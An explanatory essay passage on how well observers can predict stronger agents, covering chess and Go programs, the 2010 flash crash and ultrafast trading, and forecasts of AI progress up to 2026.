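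The gap in Go is even larger. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Nobody has measured this rate directly. If a human loses every game, the results show only that the gap is large, so the program's rating comes from games against other programs.

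A forecast of the result need not follow from forecasts of the individual moves, as Arbital shows with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are then the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move to which you gave 2%, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you thought. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad draw. An observer with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to the end, so she could work out the result from her forecasts of the moves.

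Forecasting the winner requires knowing what a player is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. In chess, the rules define the goal, and past games are evidence of ability. Before March 2016, AlphaGo had never played a match against anyone as strong as Lee Sedol, so observers knew its goal but had much less evidence about who would win.

### Where a weaker player can name the move

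Some moves are easy to predict because there is no good alternative. When one player captures a piece, the other often has to recapture at once, and a beginner can foresee that a world champion will do so. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) found that chess programs predicted human moves more accurately the better the best move was than the second best. In a very simple game, such as Hutter's example of noughts and crosses, every move can be predictable for this reason, and Arbital makes an exception for such games.

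A copy of a program predicts it perfectly if it starts from the same state and uses the same random numbers. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that the programmers of a superhuman chess program give up predicting its exact moves "without machine aid". A programmer with a copy could also play as well as the original, so the argument still holds if the programmer and her computer count together as the observer. The copy is useful for forecasting only if it runs faster than the original.

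A chess player must move within a time limit, but someone predicting the moves may not have one. If a game stops for a month, an analyst may be able to work out Deep Blue's next move, though she would still lose to it in a timed game.

Finally, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. In chess, a player may fail to predict the first move of a forced checkmate in five, then see the other four as soon as the program plays it. Many of the strongest moves can't be confirmed so easily, because their advantage appears only much later.

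### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends the argument from chess to intelligence in general. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so she can't predict them.

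Yampolskiy's proof reaches a contradiction only if a person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, or at least all the ones that make it smarter than she is. He allows that people may predict better than chance, and that they can often foresee overall behaviour without knowing the steps. The proof doesn't rule out a person who predicts 99% of the decisions. He also assumes that anyone who can name a decision is as smart as whoever makes it, which ignores speed and tools.

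Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. The theorem also applies to programs far less intelligent than people, and it doesn't rule out successfully analysing a particular program.

He concludes that unpredictability means completely safe AI will never be possible. The proof doesn't establish this either, since some guarantees don't depend on predicting actions. Even if nobody can predict a chess program's next move, its programmers can guarantee that it will be legal by letting the program choose only from legal moves.

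### Predicting people

Weaker chess players can't reliably predict the moves of stronger ones, and strong chess programs can't reliably predict the moves of weaker humans either. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this on games from the website Lichess, using nine sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900. They counted how often a program chose the same move as the human player. Stockfish, the reigning computer champion at the time, matched at most 41% of moves. Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, reached 46%.

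The researchers then trained a network like Leela's on human games, 12 million for each band, to predict the next human move rather than the best one. The resulting programs, called Maia, reached almost 53% accuracy. They were also better than Leela at predicting people's blunders. Maia doesn't search through possible continuations. Search makes a chess program stronger, but adding it to Maia made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

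So the ability to predict people's moves came from information about how they play, not from superior strength alone. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela in the study chose the same move only 47% of the time. Anyone who can always predict a player's moves must be able to play as well as that player, but two very strong players can still be poor at predicting each other.

A person whose move matches Stockfish's in 41% of positions could also predict Stockfish's move that often by guessing that it would play the move she would. She might do better by studying its style. The match rates count against Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. A version of Stockfish that looked five moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, matched the moves of players rated around 1900 in 35% of positions, while the much stronger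 version that looked fifteen moves ahead matched them in 41%.

Programs have since become somewhat better at predicting people's moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% accuracy for Maia-3 and 51.6% for the original Maia programs on the same 884,049 positions. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because players with the same rating, or even one player on different days, may choose different moves in the same position. *Matilda* (2026) reports that tuning Maia to one player's games improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 games, and that a later system can start from about 20. It also describes a network for Go that predicts human moves for players of a given strength and era.

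In practice, therefore, programs are better at predicting human moves than people are at predicting theirs. Programs can learn from millions of human games and predict even the mistakes, while a person without a computer must rely on her own judgement and the games she has studied. But she would find a program no stronger than she is just as hard to predict if it played in an unfamiliar way.

### When the favourite loses

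Ratings can also fail to predict the winner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary steers KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to defend it in time. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the attack's success rate as 97% when KataGo searches 4,096 "visits" per move, and puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. A Go expert on the 2022 project learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, although ratings alone would have given him a tiny chance.

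An Elo rating expresses strength as a single number. A success rate of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so the adversary would need a rating about 600 points above KataGo's and far above any human's. Yet Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily learn to defend against the attack, so no single list of ratings can describe these players. Someone who relied on the ratings would have bet on KataGo and lost almost every time. To predict the winner, they would have needed other information, such as a few of the adversary's earlier games.

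KataGo's developers added positions like those in the attack to its training, and the retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others, which were training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds and replacing KataGo's network with a different kind. New adversaries beat all three defences, mostly with variants of the same ring attack. Even the May 2024 version of KataGo, searching 65,536 visits per move, lost 56% of its games to one of these new adversaries.

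Still, the defences increased the computing power needed to find a new attack, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project. More search also helped against some attacks. After the nine rounds of training, a new adversary won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search visits per move but only 4% at 4,096, according to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*. Another adversary still won 42% at 65,536. Predicting whether KataGo will win therefore requires knowing how its opponent trained and how much KataGo can search, as well as how strong it usually is.

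### What players learned from the programs

In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised both Lee Sedol and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move. Anyone predicting AlphaGo's moves from how strong humans play would have been almost certain that it would move elsewhere.

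A year later the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a newer version of AlphaGo. He said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes the remark and adds that this version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later, so it had not fully mastered Go either.

Players then began to learn from the machines. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021, from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, the Go program KataGo chose its own move and estimated how much lower the chance of winning was after the human's move. If the program's move gave a 55% chance and the human's gave 52%, the human's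 move scored 97 out of 100.

The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart earlier in the game from all previously recorded games. Before the programs arrived, the new moves that made these departures scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.1 points, because new moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

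There is fairly good evidence that the professionals learned something general from the programs and didn't just memorise their moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% also rose. So did the quality of moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. However, the quality ratings came from KataGo, which is closely related to the programs that players studied, so part of the rise could come from players adopting biases that the programs share.

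Playing better and predicting a program's moves better are different things, but they are connected, because a player who chooses the program's move has in effect predicted it. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study that replayed 300 years of human games and compared the players' moves with those chosen by a program like AlphaGo Zero. The moves matched increasingly often over that period, and the agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became public.

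Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested path prediction more directly in chess. AlphaZero had taught itself by playing against itself. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right move in new positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three stages:

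1. They tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these patterns, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.
2. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any explanation in words.
3. They tried new puzzles based on the same patterns.

Together, the four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. All four improved, though one rose only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The researchers call this a proof of concept, because four people is a small sample and the lesson may have just encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. These grandmasters are among the best players in the world, and they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson, though the puzzles were unusually hard because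 they came from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, only 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

In Go, experts could soon predict the winner again, but the moves remained harder to foresee. Their sense of which moves a strong player would consider had been developed on human games, and it failed with AlphaGo. It then became a poorer guide to humans too, because professionals started leaving the old openings earlier. Someone who knew all the openings of 2015 and then stopped studying would probably predict professional games less well today. Players who study with the programs have recovered some of this foresight, and younger ones seem to have gained most. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of moves improved considerably more among young players than among older ones. It also describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players in the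 army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

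## Financial markets that move faster than people can react

Unlike a chess program, which has to wait for its opponent's move, a trading program can buy and sell many times before a person has read the first price. The fastest trading programs have to follow fairly simple rules, because complicated ones take too long to run. These programs fall short even of Vinge's weak superhumanity, which is a human mind running very fast. Their main advantage over human traders is speed, so markets come close to showing how speed alone affects foresight.

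### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about the next 20 minutes. The two agencies that regulate the markets involved, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account of this "flash crash", *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

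The market was already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., waiting buy orders for it had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion that morning. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold most positions only briefly, played a large part in what followed.

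| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell some 2,000. The E-Mini falls 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini falls another 1.7% |
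| 2:45:28 | With less than 1% of the morning's buy orders left, the exchange's computers stop E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-Mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares collapse or soar, with trades at a penny and at $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at ordinary prices |

The selling program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. It sold 75,000 contracts in twenty minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had used human traders and programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

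The crash in individual shares had a different immediate cause. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop after a large price move so that people could check what was happening. When many of these programs stopped at once, some sell orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody meant to trade. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

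According to slides from later that month (SEC, 2010), at 2:40 the S&P 500 was 4.35% below the previous day's close, and at its lowest point it was 8.58% below. It ended the day about 3% down.

On the evening of the crash, the SEC (2010) and the CFTC could say only that they were reviewing "unusual trading activity". They published a preliminary report twelve days later, and the SEC (2010) announced the full report on 1 October, 148 days after the crash. That delay was about ten thousand times as long as the twenty minutes that most needed explaining.

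The data company Nanex disputed the explanation, arguing that the selling program had only offered contracts for others to take and had made most of its sales after the price reached its lowest point. The official figures support the second claim, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. A later study contradicts the first claim, because it found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

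### What the fastest traders could foresee

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, using data that identified the accounts on both sides of each trade. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large holding. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, just under 200, as market makers. On the three earlier days, the high-frequency traders did about a third of all trading.

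Together these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, however fast they traded. In a second-by-second comparison of changes in holdings and price, high-frequency traders tended to buy while the price was rising, and market makers while it was falling. During the crash this relationship changed for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders.

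So the programs could take part in a very unusual event while trading as they normally did. In an earlier version of the paper, from May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues were more critical, writing that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else.

On the three ordinary days, the high-frequency traders could anticipate prices to some extent. When they bought more than they sold in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following twenty. Their trades predicted prices better than a forecast of "no change" did, but the traders may have caused part of the rise themselves. They often bought the last contracts on offer at a given price, so the next buyer had to pay more.

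They seem not to have foreseen the crash. They bought about $180 million worth of contracts early in the selling, then sold most of them as the price fell. Traders who had foreseen a 5% drop would have sold first.

### Crashes too short for a human reaction

The flash crash took minutes. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for crashes that give people no time to react at all. A revised version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2013. They searched Nanex's records of American share prices, which are accurate to the millisecond, for the years 2006 to 2011. An event counted as a crash if it met three conditions:

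- The price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up.
- It fell by more than 0.8%.
- The whole fall took less than 1.5 seconds.

A spike was the same pattern with the price rising instead of falling. The search found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the market. About ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

The distribution of event sizes also changed with duration. Among events longer than a second, sizes fitted a power law, in which doubling the size always divides the frequency by the same factor. The fit broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, and people often need about a second to notice a danger and act. Johnson and his colleagues conclude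 that below these times the market changes from a mixture of people and machines to an "all-machine phase".

The match with human reaction times is striking, but the data don't show who was trading. A statistical test is also more likely to reject a slightly wrong curve when there are more events, so adding thousands of short events could make the curve fail the test even if the market's behaviour had not changed. The researchers say that other statistical measures show the same transition, which partly answers this objection.

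Their explanation is that fast programs crowd into the same strategies. In their model, *N* traders see whether each of the last *m* price moves was up or down. Each trader has a few strategies and uses whichever has done best recently. There are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies in the market, so the important quantity is

η = 2^(*m*+1) / *N*

If η is above 1, there are more strategies than traders, and few traders act alike. If it is below 1, whole groups buy or sell together. For 1,000 traders with 4,096 strategies, the model gives a typical price swing of about 27 units, but with only 16 strategies the typical swing is at least 144 units.

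*Brave new world*, a review by Johnson and Zhao for the British government, gives reasons to expect trading programs to crowd into similar strategies. A program that must act within milliseconds has no time for long calculations, and the firms that write these programs hire people who have similar training and go to the same conferences. Newer AI systems might use more information and so follow more varied strategies, but if firms all relied on the same few AI models, their strategies could become similar again.

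In this model, a crash is easier to predict than ordinary trading. Suppose the programs see only the last three price moves, and that after three falls the best recent strategy for most of them is to sell. Their selling makes the price fall again, so the last three moves are still all falls and they sell again. An observer who knew how well the strategies had been doing could work out how long this would continue. A person could make the same calculation from the records, but by then the crash would be over. Johnson and his colleagues left testing such forecasts in real markets to future work.

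### One large order instead of a crowd

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) offers a more ordinary explanation. It classifies 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010, by the type of order involved. About 68% came from intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader take everything available at one exchange without waiting for that exchange to look for better prices elsewhere. Another 5% came from the way exchanges pass ordinary orders on to each other, and the remaining 27% were unclassified.

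American rules require the sender of a sweep order to also trade at the best price on every other exchange, but not at the second-best price. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50. A's next buyers want 100 shares at $49.80, 100 at $49.60 and so on, while B's next buyer wants 5,000 at $49.99. A trader can send an order for 100 shares to B and a sweep order for 1,100 to A. The sweep order fills A's bids down to $48, a fall of 4% in ten steps, while B's buyer at $49.99 buys nothing.

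Golub's explanation weakens one of the main arguments in Johnson's paper, that a market rule was unlikely to be the cause because spikes were about as common as crashes. A sweep order can buy from sellers at higher and higher prices just as easily as it can sell to buyers at lower and lower ones, so Golub's explanation also predicts both. The average event in Golub's sample involved 19 trades and about 14,000 shares, which one large order could easily produce without a crowd.

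The two explanations are partly compatible. Golub and his colleagues also think that high-frequency traders probably sent most of the orders, since ordinary investors had no access to sweep orders. Their classification describes how the price moved but not why somebody sent the order, and it leaves more than a quarter of the events unexplained. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares several years of American data and finds that liquidity, the supply of orders waiting to trade, plays a dominant role in these events. That seems closer to Golub's explanation, though crowded programs could also use up the available orders.

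If Golub is right, speed does not help much in predicting when such a crash will start. The sender of the order may know in advance, but a competing program can detect the crash only when the trades begin. The program then has a large advantage over a person, because the fastest programs could respond to a new price in two or three milliseconds, and the average event lasted 413 milliseconds.

### The same crash for different observers

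During the crash of 6 May 2010, human traders had enough time to react but not enough to understand what was happening. Johnson and Zhao point out that a person with a big enough "stop" button could in principle have halted the crash. But traders had to decide whether the prices were data errors, whether exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Trading volume in many falling securities rose almost tenfold, so people who went back to trading by hand could follow only some of them.

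Even on an ordinary day, few of them could have predicted whether the market would rise or fall in the next five minutes, but they could assume that the next price would be close to the last one. Many private investors relied on this when they placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level. They expected to get roughly that price, but some of their shares sold for a tiny fraction of it.

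For an investor who checked prices once a day, 6 May was just a bad day, with prices down about 3%. At 2:41 that afternoon, the E-Mini was easier to forecast 27 minutes ahead than four minutes ahead. A forecast of "no change" would have been wrong by more than 5% at 2:45 but nearly right at 3:08. Crashes that last less than a second usually don't show up in daily records at all. In October 2008, shares in the bank Goldman Sachs fell by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately returned to their earlier price.

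There are exceptions. When the exchange company BATS first sold its own shares to the public in March 2012, their price fell from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, and BATS withdrew them from the market. Golub and his colleagues also found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices more than doubled after a typical event and stayed wide for at least a minute, long enough for a human trader to end up paying more.

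Johnson and his colleagues also suspect a connection with much slower events, because the number of crashes and spikes grew as the 2008 financial crisis unfolded, and the ten most affected shares all belonged to financial firms. But the crisis could have caused the extra events, because more price changes will pass a fixed threshold of 0.8% when all prices are swinging more.

Regulators eventually had far better information than anyone trading that afternoon. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), they had to collect hundreds of millions of data points in unstandardised formats. Like the outsiders who study a recording of Hutter's fast simulated world, they could understand the crash only after it was over. Their records also show that buy orders had been disappearing well before 2:32. That pattern could help people recognise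 a dangerous afternoon in future, but only if it is rare on afternoons without a crash.

### Making the market wait

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a sudden price move. During the five-second pause in the E-Mini, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. Five seconds is enough time for a person to react but hardly enough to find out why a market is collapsing, so much of the benefit probably came from programs resetting and new buy orders arriving.

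The rule the SEC introduced afterwards for individual shares was much better suited to people. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every American exchange. A pause like this keeps the price from moving further while people work out what has happened, but it doesn't help anyone forecast.

The pause has to apply to every firm and exchange. On 6 May, firms that stopped their own programs gave their staff time to think, but the market kept trading without their orders and prices fell further. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too sharply. Some people told the regulators that this made things worse by sending orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers, though others thought it had helped.

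Circuit breakers of this kind can do little about the shortest crashes. The average event in Golub's sample moved the price by about 2.5%, too little to trigger the 10% rule, and lasted less than half a second. Rules that don't require anyone to react are more promising. The joint report suggested limits outside which no trade could take place, while Golub and his colleagues wanted regulators to consider banning sweep orders.

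## Forecasts of AI progress by different observers

Since 2021, several groups have made numerical forecasts of how fast AI would improve, often answering the same questions. Some followed AI research closely, some had good records of forecasting elections and wars, and a few had seen unreleased AI models. Most of the questions specified dates and scores, so anyone can compare the groups' errors.

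### The MATH contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest for professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One of the tests was MATH, a set of maths competition problems that are not multiple choice. The best AI system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. They had not expected a score that high until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected it so soon.

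The error was this large partly by chance. Google released the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so a forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

But the forecasters also gave far too little probability to a jump of that size, partly because the contest's website limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years later.

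The errors on the other tests were smaller and went in both directions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary school to postgraduate level, the forecast was 57% and the result was 68%. AI improved more slowly than forecast at recognising images altered to fool it.

A year later, some observers did much better. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was also well within his range for that test. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, did slightly better. The contest's professional forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Two tests are limited evidence, but they show that AI progress could surprise nearly everyone one year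 and be fairly easy to forecast the next.

### A gold medal that few expected in 2025

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to 169 participants, including superforecasters (generalists with unusually good forecasting records) and experts in fields such as AI and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts for the first 38 questions to come due. Four of these questions were about AI tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

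| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the combination about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would have. But better language models raised all four scores, so the results were not independent and the real gap in foresight was smaller.

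Part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts came from information that was only weeks old. In the first round, most superforecasters thought a MATH score above 55% in 2024 was very unlikely. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing Google's 50.3% result, which came out close to the deadline. He thinks the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it in time.

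The olympiad result was also partly due to luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), an olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. The AI systems could win gold by solving the other five. With a more typical exam, they might not have won gold until a year later, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have seemed more accurate.

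Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than they would have by assuming no change or by extending the current trend. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' advantage on AI therefore came from knowing that field rather than from better general judgement.

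### Research problems

The research organisation Epoch AI compiled FrontierMath, a mathematics test with problems that can challenge specialists. It is harder than olympiads, whose problems are difficult for gifted teenagers but have answers that mathematicians know. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath* reports that about forty strong mathematics students and experts attempted some of the problems in teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A small OpenAI model already beat the average team, but it solved fewer problems than all the teams combined.

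Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, opened in July 2025, when the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in between Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant about 9% of the rest, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

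Such a rise can look like a sudden break even when the underlying improvement is steady. If a system's odds of solving a problem (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) double every six weeks, a score of 5% becomes 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% over the first thirty weeks, and 98% after about fourteen months. Someone who extended a straight line from the first two scores would expect only about 50% by then.

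Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to a forecasting panel, says he underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the actual score at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

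Forecasts about unsolved problems were even further off. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had an accepted solution when these forecasts were made. In 2025, the median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd himself gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

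In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the result, and Todd says doing so could take years. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. The panel's question counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI, so this dispute matters less to it than whether the proof is correct.

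### Proofs that people can check but not follow

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the rest.

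People can accept a result proved in Lean without following the argument, just as they can check a number's factors by multiplying them without knowing how anyone found them. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If it does, the proof establishes that the result is true, even for people who could never have found the proof themselves.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae also quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's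 work.

It is unclear whether the difficulty lies in the ideas or only in the writing. Bad writing is common in mathematics, and a patient expert can often rewrite an obscure proof so that others can use it. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's strongest commercial service, so the length of the reasoning is probably not the obstacle. The question is closer to the one Vinge raised about strong superhumanity, whether a recording of a better mind's work would help people who had as much time as they wanted.

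The experiment with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero suggests a way to find out. Mathematicians could study some of the proofs and then attempt new problems that need the same ideas. If they did better than colleagues who had not seen the proofs, they would have gained understanding as well as certainty.

Another kind of understanding would be knowing which problems the model will solve next. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results represents one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Without them, outsiders can use 9% as a baseline but have little chance of learning how the problems the model can solve differ from those it can't.

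### What the 2026 panel expected

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. Its "80% time horizon" is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how far this horizon would rise. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts.

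| Question about the 80% time horizon | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians. Todd had forecast about 6 hours.

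The three groups' medians for the end of 2026 are nearly the same, but the groups disagreed greatly about what would follow. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a little over one doubling in eight months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours requires about the same proportional increase, but the experts' median date implies that it would take three or four years, and the public's implies about ten. Either these groups expected progress to slow sharply soon after the survey, or they considered each question separately and didn't notice what their answers implied together. The superforecasters' answers are more consistent, implying that the next doubling would take between one and two years.

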